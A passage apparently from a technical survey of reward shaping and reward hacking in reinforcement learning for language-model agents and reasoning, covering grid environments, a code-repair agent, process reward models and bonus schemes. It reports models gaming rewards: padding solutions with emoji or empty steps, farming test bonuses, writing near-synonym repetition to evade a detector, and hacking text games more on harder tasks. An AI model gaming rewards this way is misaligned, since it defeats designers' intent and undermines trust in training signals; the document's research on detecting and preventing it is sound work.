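In Island Navigation, the agent must reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 50, each step gives −1, and stepping into the water ends the episode. The best route returns 46. An agent that wanders for all 50 steps of the language-model version returns −50, while one that walks into the water on its second step returns −2. By the early-exit threshold given earlier, searching for the goal has a higher expected return than walking into the water only if the agent would find the goal more than half the time.

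The Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water. Çağatan and Zhao found that the models wrongly treated water as the goal, probably because both end the episode. GRPO then reinforced this error, since a short fatal episode incurs fewer step costs than a long, aimless one. In one run, the 14B model learned to reach the goal, but this result wasn't stable across runs.

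Before training, the 14B model averaged −2.1, the score an agent would get by entering the water after about two steps in almost every episode. The other three models averaged between −3 and −8. The models therefore seem to have tended to walk into the water even before training, and the step cost favored keeping that behavior.

A second environment in the same experiments supports the explanation. In Distributional Shift, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava, which ends the episode and carries an extra penalty of 50. Dying on the second step returns −52, slightly worse than wandering for 50 steps. GRPO succeeded there at every model size, even though the untrained models did just as badly as on the island. On the island, where an early death brought almost no penalty, the smaller models kept dying. The two maps also differ in layout, so this isn't a clean test of the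 penalty.

Leike and colleagues report that A2C and Rainbow learned to reach the goal on the island but stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. Those agents start with random moves and train for a million steps, so they sometimes reach the goal by chance. A language model that has already mistaken the water for the goal may never find the real one.

### Four remedies for poor exploration

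Çağatan and Zhao attribute these failures to a lack of exploration. They think the models are competent enough to find a nearby source of reward immediately, and then never discover the safer behaviour. They tried four remedies, mostly in another environment, Absent Supervisor, where a shortcut to the goal crosses a tile that carries a penalty of 30. The penalty applies only when a supervisor is present, which is in half of the episodes, but the hidden score deducts it every time.

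The first remedy was to assign credit more finely by replacing GRPO with GiGPO, which also compares individual actions that different attempts took from the same state. The models learned the same behaviour as before in both Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation.

Prompts that encouraged the model to visit unfamiliar areas and consider alternatives to the obvious move made it explore more at first, but it returned to the shortcut once it had found how much reward the shortcut gave. Giving the model a record of its last ten steps instead of two, so that the record would show its repetition, didn't help either.

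Finally, they tried an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for keeping its choices varied. At a weight of 0.01, it didn't remove any of the exploits, and at 0.1, the model produced incoherent text and training broke down. Çağatan and Zhao point out that the bonus varies individual words, whereas the models needed to commit to a different route for many steps.

Exploration can help only if the designer's preferred behaviour earns more visible reward once the agent finds it. In the Boat Race, the lap earns no more than the loop, so a model that had tried both would still have no reason to choose the lap. Finer credit assignment wouldn't help either, because the individual rewards are the same. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more when the supervisor is absent. Gallego gives returns of 47 for the shortcut and 41 for the safe route. The visible reward favours the right behaviour only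 in Island Navigation, where GiGPO probably failed because it had too few successful attempts to compare with failed ones.

Changing the reward can do more than these remedies. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* adds a small penalty for any step that produces an observation the agent has already had in that episode. This reduced repeated actions in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. On the Boat Race track, the same penalty would break the tie between racing and going back and forth, because a lap visits seven new cells and going back and forth visits only one. This advantage would last for just one lap, since every cell is then familiar and both behaviors earn the same.

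### A code-repair agent that kept running tests

The Boat Race has one bonus and one cost. Two students tested a longer list of bonuses and penalties for their 2026 final project in a Stanford reinforcement learning course. Their training runs were short, but they compared three rewards on the same task, with five runs per reward, and recorded which actions the agent took.

The task was to repair faulty Python programs. A language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote the code without further training. A very small network, with about 7,000 parameters, learned to choose among eight actions, including editing the code, writing a new test, running the tests and ending the episode. Its input didn't include the code, only 30 numbers describing such things as the change in failing tests and its last three actions. An episode could last up to 20 steps. In all three versions, the network received a reward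 of 1 if it ended the episode with every available test passing.

One version added eight shaping terms, which the students hoped would encourage careful checking:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| First test run after an edit | +0.02 |
| Fewer failing tests, for each test | +0.05 |
| New valid test | +0.05 |
| New test that catches an existing bug | +0.10 |
| Ending the episode without testing | −0.05 |
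| Repeating an action | −0.02 |
| Syntax error | −0.05 |
| Too many redundant tests | −0.02 |

All five runs with these terms ended with a 0% pass rate on 29 held-out problems. A policy that chose actions at random passed about 48% of them, so training had made the network worse than chance.

Late in training, the networks used most of their budget on tests and seldom submitted a repair, which is the only way to earn the reward of 1. Running the tests made up 31% of their actions, compared with 8% in the version that penalized computation. Ending the episode made up 4%, compared with 19%, and the average episode lasted 14.5 steps instead of 5.2.

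Four of the five networks learned the task at first. After nine updates, they passed 80% to 90% of a smaller set of ten monitoring problems, but by update 29 all were at zero. A short test run would not have revealed the problem with the reward.

### Why two safeguards failed

The collapse happened despite two safeguards against repetition in this reward. The network had at first earned 0.02 for every test run after an edit, but the students changed the rule so that only the first run counted. They also included a penalty for repeating an action.

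A network could get around them. A new valid test that catches an existing bug earns 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. If the network alternates between writing such a test and running the tests, it never repeats an action consecutively and so avoids the repetition penalty. Ten rounds fill the 20 steps and earn 1.5, more than the 1 for a successful repair, provided each test counts as new. Even if the network wrote only ordinary valid tests, the repetition penalty would still leave 0.03 of each 0.05 bonus.

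The bonus for catching a bug also gives the network a reason to leave the bug in place, since a test can't catch a bug that is no longer there. Another loop is possible because fixing a failing test earns 0.05 but breaking a passing one carries no penalty. A network could in principle break a test and repair it over and over, much as the bicycle rode in circles.

The students didn't remove the terms one at a time, so their results don't identify which bonus caused the collapse. The reward arithmetic doesn't fully explain it either, because the best policy under these rules would collect bonuses for most of the episode and then submit a working repair at the end. The networks missed that extra reward, perhaps because they hadn't yet learned when ending the episode was worthwhile by the time they learned to avoid it.

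### One charge at the end

The version that penalized computation had no intermediate bonuses. At the end of each episode, it deducted 0.1 for every 2,500 tokens the language model had used and 0.01 for every test run. Rerunning a test could therefore only lower the return. The penalties were also too small to encourage quitting. An attempt that used 2,500 tokens and five test runs would lose 0.15, so it was worth making whenever the chance of success was above 15%.

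Networks trained with this charge passed 78.2% of the held-out problems and used 3.42 calls to the language model per problem. Networks trained with only the reward of 1 for success passed 73.6% and used 4.84 calls. The uncertainty ranges of the two pass rates overlap, so the charge may not have improved accuracy, but it clearly didn't do the kind of harm that the eight terms did.

This comparison is limited evidence for two reasons. Neither network moved far from choosing at random during its roughly 4,000 training steps, so the experiment doesn't show that the charge would remain harmless in a longer run. The language model alone, asked once for a solution, passed 79.3%, and the best network only matched that result while using more than three times as many calls.

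### From small environments to large systems

Repeated runs in a small environment can show how often training finds an exploit there. Leike and colleagues caution that such tests can reveal a problem but cannot prove that none exists. They also argue that an algorithm that fails in a simple grid is unlikely to be safe in a complicated setting. The island results are a partial exception, because small models drowned after misreading the map, while all four larger models in the untrained tests averaged at least 43.7 out of a possible 46.

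The effect of model size on a failure depends on the failure's cause. An early exit is attractive when the agent rarely succeeds, so a more capable model may stop exiting early. The loop in the Boat Race, however, earns as much reward as the lap no matter how capable the agent is, and it appeared at every size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. If an exploit earns more than the intended behaviour, as closing tickets does, a more capable agent may only find it sooner.

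*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two larger, related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same tool-use tasks. R1-Zero, the one shaped by reinforcement learning, exploited the scoring substantially more often. This agrees with the finding that GRPO produced the loop in the Boat Race, but comparing two finished models can't separate the effect of step costs or bonuses from that of the rest of the training reward.

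Difficulty matters for large models too. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in text games and found that most hacked the reward more often as the games got harder, which is consistent with the arithmetic of quitting. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced the hacking but didn't eliminate it. Models that kept a memory between games tended to hack again once they had started.

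Experiments on small grids can't show how often such exploits occur in practice. A person can list every exploitable loop on an eight-cell track, but not in an environment where an agent writes programs and calls dozens of tools. The code-repair task had only eight actions and eight shaping terms, and its designers still missed a way for the network to collect bonuses without submitting a repair.

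## Experiments on rewarding each step of a language model's reasoning

Designers who can't list all the useful intermediate steps in advance can train a second model to recognise them. When a language model solves a mathematics problem, a process reward model (PRM) reads the problem and the solution so far and gives the latest step a score, often between 0 and 1. If training adds that score to the reward, the language model gets a progress bonus after every step, before it states an answer.

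PRMs are good at choosing among finished solutions. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) had their PRM choose among 1,024 solutions to each problem in MATH, a standard set of competition problems. Its choice was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer and 42.4% for a single attempt. Choosing among existing solutions doesn't change them, whereas reinforcement learning pushes the model towards whatever the PRM overrates. Reinforcement learning also normally adds up the step scores, so the reward depends on how many steps the model writes.

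### Padding a solution with emoji

If no score is negative, an extra step can't lower the total. Ten useful steps at 0.9 earn 9, and fifty pointless steps at 0.2 earn another 10. The corridor's checkpoint bonus has the same problem when there is no step cost, except that the agent there has to walk back to collect the bonus again.

Gao, Xu and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024). They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 5, and each step also earned its PRM score, which was at most 1. The model solved 24.90% of the MATH test problems before training, but only 11.16% after one pass through the training data with these rewards. Five passes with the success reward alone raised the original model's score to 30.58%.

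The model had learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one response to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, the first few steps were sensible things to do and scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later, an emoji scored 0.20, and the steps "ready" and "nothing" scored 0.12 and 0.13. The whole response had a return of 146.42, and since no step can earn more than 1, it must have contained more than 140 steps.

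The PRM gave the emptiest steps low scores, so the problem comes largely from summing the scores. Even at 0.12 each, 42 empty steps earn more than a correct answer.

The labels in the PRM's training data probably made the problem worse. A larger model wrote eight continuations from each step of a sample solution, and the step was labeled correct if any of them reached the right answer. These labels show whether a solution can still succeed. Padding such as "Step done" after sound reasoning doesn't change that, so it would usually be labeled correct.

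### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to keep the total from growing with the number of steps. Clip replaces a step's score r with

min(r − η, 0),

where η is a threshold that the designer chooses. With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 earns 0, a doubtful step that scores 0.7 loses 0.2, and an emoji that scores 0.2 loses 0.7. No step earns a positive reward, so padding can at best break even. Like any reward that contains only penalties, Clip alone would favour writing almost nothing, but the reward of 5 for a correct answer counteracts this.

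Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. If a solution has K steps with scores r₁ to r_K, step k earns r_k − r_{k+1}. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step earns only the reward for a correct answer. The process rewards then add up to

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + r_{K−1} = r₁.

Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.95. Their rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0, for a total of 0.9. If the model inserts ten copies of the third step, each copy adds a reward of 0, so the total is still 0.9.

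### Delta subtracts the other way round

Scores also cancel in potential-based shaping, but there each step's reward is the new score minus the old one. A step that raises the score from 0.6 to 0.9 receives 0.3. Under Delta, the step before it receives 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, which looks like a punishment for making progress.

In training, a step's credit depends on the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. With Delta, the process rewards from step k onwards add up to r_k, the step's own score. A good step therefore gets more credit than a bad one, and nothing the model writes later changes that part of the credit.

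With potential-based shaping, no discounting and a final potential of zero, the shaping rewards from step k onwards add up to −r_{k−1}. This sum depends only on what the model wrote before step k, so it is the same for every version of step k. Such shaping helps only if training also uses a value function's estimates.

Delta gives a stronger signal but does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same, because the total reward includes the first step's score, which depends on what the model writes. With the weights that Gao and colleagues used, raising that score from 0 to 1 would offset a drop of 20 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer.

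Delta also leaves a small incentive to put off finishing, because the last step gets credit only for the correct answer, while each earlier step also gets credit for its own score. This incentive doesn't grow with the number of steps, and applying Clip first removes it, because clipped scores are never above zero.

### How much the fixes gained

The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set when the model always picks the most likely next token (greedy) and when it picks at random according to its probabilities (sampling). An outcome reward model gives the complete solution a single score.

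| Reward during training | Greedy (%) | Sampling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Success only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Success and outcome reward model | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Success and PRM, after 1 pass | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Success and normalised PRM, after 2 passes | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Success and normalised PRM, after 5 passes | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Success and PRM with Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
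| Success and PRM with Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Success and PRM with both | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Both fixes clearly prevented the collapse, but the evidence that the PRM then improved accuracy is much weaker. With both fixes, greedy accuracy was 0.86 percentage points higher than with the success reward alone, or 43 more problems solved out of 5,000. A second training run could plausibly change a difference of that size.

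Results from other models make a small benefit more likely. Gao and colleagues compared the combination with the success reward alone on six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. With the combination, greedy accuracy on MATH was 0.2 to 0.9 points higher in five models and 0.4 points lower in the other. Sampling accuracy was 0.4 to 1.8 points higher in all six.

Normalising the scores, a standard way to keep rewards on a common scale, only delayed the collapse. After two passes, the run with normalised scores still looked almost as good as the run with the success reward alone.

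### Why a length penalty and an average weren't enough

Gao and colleagues also tested two simpler remedies by padding correct solutions. They added nonsense steps to the end, repeated a step from the middle or repeated the last sentence, then compared each padded solution's return with that of the original.

One remedy was a penalty for each step. If the penalty is a constant c, repeating a step increases the total reward whenever the step's score is above c. A penalty of 0.3 would stop a model from adding emoji, but copying a sound step that scores 0.9 would still earn 0.6 each time. A penalty of 0.95 would stop most copying, but it would also give most honest steps a negative net reward and so encourage very short answers.

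Gao and colleagues describe their penalty as constant, but their formula multiplies it by the step's number. Under this formula, repeating any step eventually lowers the return, though possibly too late to help. With c = 0.01, copying a step that scores 0.9 raises the return until step 90. In their test, even with the length penalty, solutions with nonsense steps or repeated middle steps got much higher returns than the original solution.

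The other remedy, length normalisation, divides the total score by the number of steps, so the return is the average score. A model can still raise this average by repeating its best step, although nonsense steps lower it. If three steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.95, their average is 0.82, and ten more copies of the last step raise it to 0.92. Length normalisation favoured the padded solution when the last sentence appeared often enough.

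### The lowest score instead of the sum

A PRM that gives negative scores to wrong steps doesn't solve the problem either. Cheng and colleagues trained such a PRM on step labels from human annotators and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they summed the PRM's scores, the run collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30.

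One of their training examples shows how this can happen. A response to a problem about complex numbers had three planning steps followed by six calculation steps, some of them wrong. Adding up the scores from each planning step to the end of the response gave 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, so training made these steps more likely. The sums for the six calculation steps were all negative, even for one that scored 0.90, because of the mistakes that came after it. The easiest way for the model to keep the planning rewards and avoid the losses is to plan and never calculate.

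PURE, the method Cheng and colleagues propose, uses the lowest score instead of the sum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get 0. In the example, the worst score was −0.70, so the three planning steps would each get −0.70 instead of a positive return. The software approximates this by weighting each score r in proportion to exp(−r/T), with T = 0.1, so that the lowest score dominates the sum.

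With PURE and no checking of final answers, the same model averaged 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 it averaged when rewarded only for correct answers. PURE also needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks. But at step 270 the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

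They describe three ways in which their models exploited the PRM:

| What the model wrote | Why it paid | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Plans without a calculation | Planning steps scored highly, and summing widened their advantage | Use the lowest score |
| The whole solution as one step | The baseline used to calculate advantages penalized responses with more steps | Calculate the baseline per token |
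| "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing | The PRM gave these a high score without knowing that no solution would follow | Check some final answers |

The software used blank lines to separate steps. The model stopped writing them, so a whole solution counted as one step. The solution could be as long as before, but the process reward model (PRM) could no longer score its parts separately.

The empty responses are the reverse of the emoji problem. Adding a step can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so using the minimum doesn't encourage padding, but it does encourage stopping before a mistake. Cheng and colleagues blame the design of the PRM, which scores each step using only the text up to that point and so can't distinguish a polite remark that opens a solution from one that replaces it. Both explanations probably apply.

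Checking the final answers to 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3, 5 points above the result with correct answers alone. Most of that gain comes from AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 questions, where the score rose from 60% to 82.5%. The average gain on the other four benchmarks is about 0.6 points. Two other base models also did better with the mixture, by 2.7 and 3.8 points on average.

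Checking the answers didn't prevent repetition. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards, another model began to write long, highly repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer. These responses first appeared at training step 361, and training had collapsed by step 365. They then tried withholding the reward from responses in which a detector found identical stretches of text, but the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms.

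### Tying each step to the final answer

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM). CRM's reward model estimates h, the probability that a step takes the solution off course, given that all earlier steps were sound. The step's reward is log(1 − h).

If a step has a 10% chance of being the first mistake, its reward is log 0.9, or about −0.105. Twenty such steps add up to about −2.1, which is log 0.9²⁰, or about log 0.12. The total is the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole solution is right. An empty step that can't introduce a mistake earns 0, and every other step earns less, so padding doesn't raise the total.

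Zhang and colleagues derive this reward from potential-based shaping, using the logarithm of the probability of being on course as the potential. Shaping's guarantee doesn't carry over, because it requires the potential to be zero at the end. CRM keeps the final potential because it is the only reward the model gets when nobody checks the answers. CRM is therefore only as good as its estimate of whether a solution is right.

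They compared CRM with an ordinary PRM and with PQM, a reward model trained to rank steps against each other, again by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B without checking its answers. To measure repetition, they calculated the shares of two-word and three-word sequences in a response that repeat an earlier one, and took the larger share. Training stayed stable with CRM, but with the ordinary PRM and PQM, the repeat score rose almost to its maximum of 1, and responses grew longer as accuracy fell. One answer about an arithmetic sequence restated "Sum of the first 9 terms" several times and then broke down into fragments such as "Let9".

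On MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, the model trained with CRM scored 77.8%, compared with 71.6% for the ordinary PRM, 76.0% for PURE and 76.2% for a reward based on checked answers. CRM's largest lead over PURE was on the AIME24 competition, 43.3% to 26.6%, but that is a gap of only five problems out of 30. Adding the checked-answer reward to CRM lowered its AIME24 score to 33.3%, which suggests that chance plays a large part in these numbers.

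Three variations of the reward failed in the opposite way, making responses very short. Two of them used the logarithm of the ordinary PRM's and PQM's scores. Shorter responses are expected here, because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative and each extra step therefore lowers the total reward. The third used 1 − h instead of its logarithm. That reward is never negative and should have encouraged longer responses, but they shrank too, so length evidently depends on more than the sign of the step reward.

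### Identical critiques

Capping the total doesn't help if the scorer overrates repetition. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to compare two answers to a question, write critiques of them and name the better one. A model received a reward of 1 for naming the right answer, and could receive one further bonus if another language model judged its critiques similar enough to a human reviewer's.

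At first, the researchers measured the similarity between the model's critiques and a human's by recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. An extra critique can't lower recall, so the model wrote far too many. Its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

They switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of the model's critiques that match a human one). Late in long training runs, the model began to repeat the same critique. Its responses became very long and the bonus rose, but it chose the right answer less often.

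Copies of a matching critique can raise an F1 score if the scorer counts each one as a match. Suppose the human made two points and the model writes four critiques, one of which matches. Precision is 0.25, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.33, below the 0.5 needed for the bonus. Six more copies of the matching critique raise precision to 0.7 and F1 to 0.58, which earns the bonus.

Wang and colleagues changed the scorer's instructions so that it first checks whether the model has repeated an argument. They don't report a comparison with and without this check. The detector that Cheng and colleagues tried failed against paraphrases, which a language model should recognise better than a program that compares strings of text.

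### Rewards for length and penalties for repetition

A designer can also make the reward depend on the number of tokens. Length is often hard to control even when the reward doesn't depend on it. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Both models' responses grew until many exceeded the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell.

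To stabilise the length, they introduced the cosine reward, which depends on both correctness and length and follows a smooth curve between values that the designer sets. It gives correct answers a higher reward when they are shorter, but penalises wrong answers less when they are longer, because the model should think longer about problems it finds hard. A response that reaches the length limit gets a separate penalty.

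The cosine reward made length and accuracy more stable, but a model could still exploit it on hard problems. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 if the answer is very short and 0.5 if it is nearly as long as the limit. A model that cannot solve the problem can still halve its penalty by writing more, most easily by repeating itself. With enough training, the 8B model began to do this. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. The pressure to repeat was strongest when the model was getting few problems right.

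Response length depended heavily on the curve's settings. When longer correct answers earned more than shorter ones, length grew explosively. Responses also became longer when the reward for a correct answer was low relative to the reward for a wrong one. Yeo and colleagues interpret this as learned risk aversion, since the model then has to be more confident in an answer before it is worth giving.

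To fix this, they penalized repeated sequences of words and applied the penalty to the repeated tokens themselves. The penalty worked best with a lower discount factor than the reward for correctness. Without discounting, a penalty for a phrase at token 5,000 would count against all the tokens before it, including sound reasoning at the start. With γ = 0.99, a token 100 places earlier receives 37% of the penalty and one 1,000 places earlier receives almost none, so the penalty mainly affects tokens near the repetition.

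The reward for a correct answer needs a higher discount factor, because early reasoning may have made the answer possible. When Yeo and colleagues lowered this discount factor too far, the model quickly abandoned any approach that didn't lead straight to an answer, and its accuracy fell. They therefore changed PPO to use a separate discount factor for each reward. Of two runs with the cosine reward, the one with the repetition penalty gave shorter responses and scored better on the test benchmarks.

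### Larger models and later methods

Gao and colleagues tested Clip and Delta, and Cheng and colleagues tested PURE, on models with up to 7 billion parameters. Yeo and colleagues tried a 32-billion-parameter model but gave up because it would have taken too many GPUs. The arithmetic behind the padding doesn't depend on model size, so a bound on the total reward should matter just as much for larger models. Fixes that rely on recognising bad text, such as repetition detectors, are more likely to weaken as models get better at varying their wording.

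It remains unsettled whether PRMs should be used in training at all. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, reports that PRMs are often better than outcome reward models at selecting solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear and outcome rewards sometimes do better. Liu and colleagues suggest that PRM scores are noisier because there are too few good labels for individual steps.

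Several later methods in the survey limit how they use a PRM's scores. VPPO uses the PRM only to find the first wrong step, then rewards the steps before it and penalizes the rest. PAPO uses process scores only to compare responses that reached the correct answer, so a response with a wrong answer gets no reward for well-rated steps.

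## Experiments on bonuses paid once or only on success

A designer can limit how often the agent receives a bonus instead of changing its size. If entering cell 2 of the corridor earns the bonus only once per episode, the direct route still returns 10.6, but 100 steps of looping return 1 − 10 = −9 instead of 40. Looping first and reaching the exit on the last step returns 1 instead of 49. Each round trip after the first entry lowers the return by 0.2.

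### What the agent has to know

Under this rule, a step from cell 1 into cell 2 earns 0.9 the first time in an episode and −0.1 after that. An agent that observes only its cell can't tell these cases apart, so it learns an average. If half of its entries into cell 2 are the first of their episode, the average is 0.4, and a round trip from cell 2 appears to gain 0.3 when it may lose 0.2. The agent can then keep looping for a bonus it has already received. To prevent this, the state must also record whether the agent has received the bonus.

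*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a general way to add such records. A reward machine has a small set of states and rules for moving between them, and it runs alongside the environment. At each step it takes in the relevant events that just happened, moves to its next state and outputs a reward. In the paper's example, an agent has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine changes state when the agent picks up the coffee, and reaching the office then earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. Reaching the office without coffee earns nothing, and breaking a decoration ends the task without a reward.

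The reward for entering the office depends on what the agent has already done, but the agent's position and the machine's state together contain all the history that matters. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore have the agent choose its actions using both.

The corridor needs a machine with two states, "unpaid" and "paid". Entering cell 2 in the unpaid state earns 1 and switches the machine to paid, where entering cell 2 earns nothing. A task with ten milestones needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states if the agent can reach them in any order, but only 11 if the order is fixed. A reward machine can't express a reward that depends on an unlimited count of visits, but it can cap how many entries are rewarded. A cap of three takes four states.

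A language model can in principle work out from its transcript which milestones it has already reached.

### Actions that re-arm a bonus

A once-only rule fails if the agent can reset the record of whether it has received the bonus. The code-repair agent received a bonus of 0.02 for the first test run after each edit, so even a pointless edit made the bonus available again.

Suppose returning to cell 0 does the same for the bonus in cell 2. The agent can walk from cell 0 to cell 2 and back in four steps, earning a bonus of 1 and losing 0.4 to step costs. Over 100 steps it collects 25 bonuses for a return of 15, more than the direct route. If it uses the last two steps to reach the exit, its return is 25.

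A loop is still profitable when b > kc, but k now includes the steps needed to reset the bonus. A designer can check a reward machine for such resets without knowing the environment. If no path leads from collecting a bonus back to a state where that bonus is available, the agent can collect it at most once.

For code repair, a designer could give a bonus only when the number of failing tests drops below its lowest value so far in the episode. With a bonus of 0.05 per test, an agent that starts with six failing tests could earn at most 0.30, however often it edits the code. This works only if the agent can't delete tests.

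### One-time bonuses and easier environments

Removing the loop doesn't ensure that the agent finishes the task. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues, 2020) compared one-time bonuses with two alternatives on small grid tasks. In one task, the agent had to pick up an axe and catch a deer. In another, it had to get wood and metal from workers and combine them into an axe.

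Every agent received 100 for completing the task. With the one-time bonus, it also received 1 for picking up an intermediate object and lost 100 for dropping it. With the distance reward, it also received 1 for a pick-up, but lost 0.01 per step for each unit of distance to its next subgoal. The third approach made the training environment easier and either left the reward unchanged or added 1 per pick-up. In the hunting task, for example, some deer at first walked towards the agent. Once it had eaten those, only deer that fled were left.

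Co-Reyes and colleagues trained the agents in one long run without resets, then tested them in the original environments. Agents trained in the easier environments did best on every task, most clearly in hunting and axe-making.

An easier environment serves the same purpose as a progress bonus because it brings the first reward closer. In the axe-making task, an agent acting at random took an average of 908 steps to reach its first reward in the original environment and 407 in the easier one, though both numbers varied widely. Without the extra reward for pick-ups, the only reward is for the task itself. But the designer has to be able to change the environment, which isn't always possible.

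Some agents trained with the one-time bonus behaved strangely. One picked up the metal, then kept dropping it and picking it up again until its 100 steps ran out. Another picked up the axe and stood still. Co-Reyes and colleagues attribute this to bias from the shaping reward, but neither behaviour earned a further bonus, and dropping the metal should have greatly reduced the agent's total reward. Part of the explanation may be that the agent couldn't tell whether it had already received the bonus, because it observed only the nearby squares and what it was carrying, and its network had no memory.

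These are individual examples, and the one-time bonus wasn't always the worst option. In a version of axe-making with walls, agents with the one-time bonus moved around most of the grid, while agents with the distance reward got stuck in corners.

### Taking the bonus back after a success

A bonus that the agent can collect only once can still encourage detours. An agent that earns a bonus for visiting each of 36 objects has an incentive to visit them all before it does its task. Mirchandani and colleagues remove this incentive by deducting the accumulated bonuses at the last step of a successful episode, a method they call neutralisation.

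The ELLA method trains agents to follow instructions such as "put the red ball next to the blue box" in a grid of rooms. The agent receives a bonus λ the first time it completes a simpler instruction, such as going to the red ball, if a classifier predicts that doing so helps complete the main instruction. The classifier initially treats every simple instruction as relevant, then learns which ones successful episodes have in common. Early in training, the agent therefore gets many bonuses for completing irrelevant instructions.

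A bonus λ at step t adds γᵗλ to the return, and a deduction D at the last step N subtracts γᴺD. These cancel when

D = the sum of γᵗ⁻ᴺλ over every step t that earned a bonus.

When γ is below 1, the deduction must be larger than the bonuses because it comes later. In the corridor with γ = 0.99, the agent receives a bonus of 1 on step 2 and exits on step 4, so the deduction is 1/0.99², or about 1.02. Every successful episode then has the same return as it would without bonuses, and a detour only delays the reward for success.

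The agent keeps its bonuses after a failed episode. Deducting them after failures too would also preserve the best policy, but the agent would then earn no more total reward for a failed attempt that made progress than for one that made none. Mirchandani and colleagues expected this to slow learning.

Keeping the bonuses after failures creates a different risk, because the agent gives them up by succeeding. If success is worth 10 and the bonuses add up to 12, the agent does best to collect them all and then stop short of finishing. To rule this out, the bonuses must add up to less than the smallest reward for success. With n simple instructions, a time limit of H steps and a reward of R for succeeding at the last moment, it is enough that

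λ < γᴴR/n.

In one of their tasks, n = 36, H = 128, γ = 0.99 and R = 2, so λ must be below about 0.015, while a quick success earns almost 20. Such a small bonus may have little effect on learning, so they allow a larger one if the designer knows that good solutions are short or that only a few of the simple instructions apply in each episode.

In most of the six environments, agents trained with ELLA needed less experience to learn than those trained with ordinary PPO. ELLA helped when the agent had to find a key of the right colour before it could open a door, but not when the simple instructions were about as hard as the main task. Each comparison used three runs per method. The experiments varied the classifiers and the size of the bonus but not the final deduction, so they don't show how much the deduction contributed.

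### Withholding the bonus after a failure

A success-gated bonus is a progress bonus that the agent receives only if the episode ends in success. Practitioners give similar advice for agents that carry out tasks on websites. The table shows several rules applied to the corridor's bonus of 1, without discounting.

| When cell 2 earns the bonus | Direct route | Loop for 100 steps | Loop, then exit on step 100 | Never reach cell 2 |
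|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry | 10.6 | 40 | 49 | −10 |
| First entry | 10.6 | −9 | 1 | −10 |
| First entry, deducted after a success | 9.6 | −9 | 0 | −10 |
| Every entry, only after a success | 10.6 | −10 | 49 | −10 |
| First entry, only after a success | 10.6 | −10 | 1 | −10 |

With a success gate, an agent that loops until time runs out gets no reward for looping. But an agent can still loop first, finish at the end and earn a return of 49. It can also pad a correct solution to collect more reward. A designer who uses a success gate therefore also needs a once-only rule or some other limit on the total bonus.

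The success gate also removes guidance from failed attempts. An agent that reaches cell 2 and fails gets the same return as one that never gets there. When every attempt in a GRPO group fails, a once-only bonus without the gate still favours the attempts that reached cell 2. With the gate, every return is −10 and the model learns nothing from the group. The gate therefore removes progress bonuses on tasks where every attempt fails, which are the tasks designers mainly add them for.

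### Scoring the reasoning behind code that passes

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*, tested a success gate on code generation. A reward model read the reasoning that a language model wrote before its code and gave it a score T between 0 and 1. The total reward was

F + P + P × T,

where F is 1 if the response has the right format, and P is 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise. Correctly formatted code that fails a test earns 1 however good its reasoning looks, while code that passes earns between 2 and 3. Conditional Reward Modeling also ties the reward for reasoning to success, but it relies on an estimated probability instead of a test.

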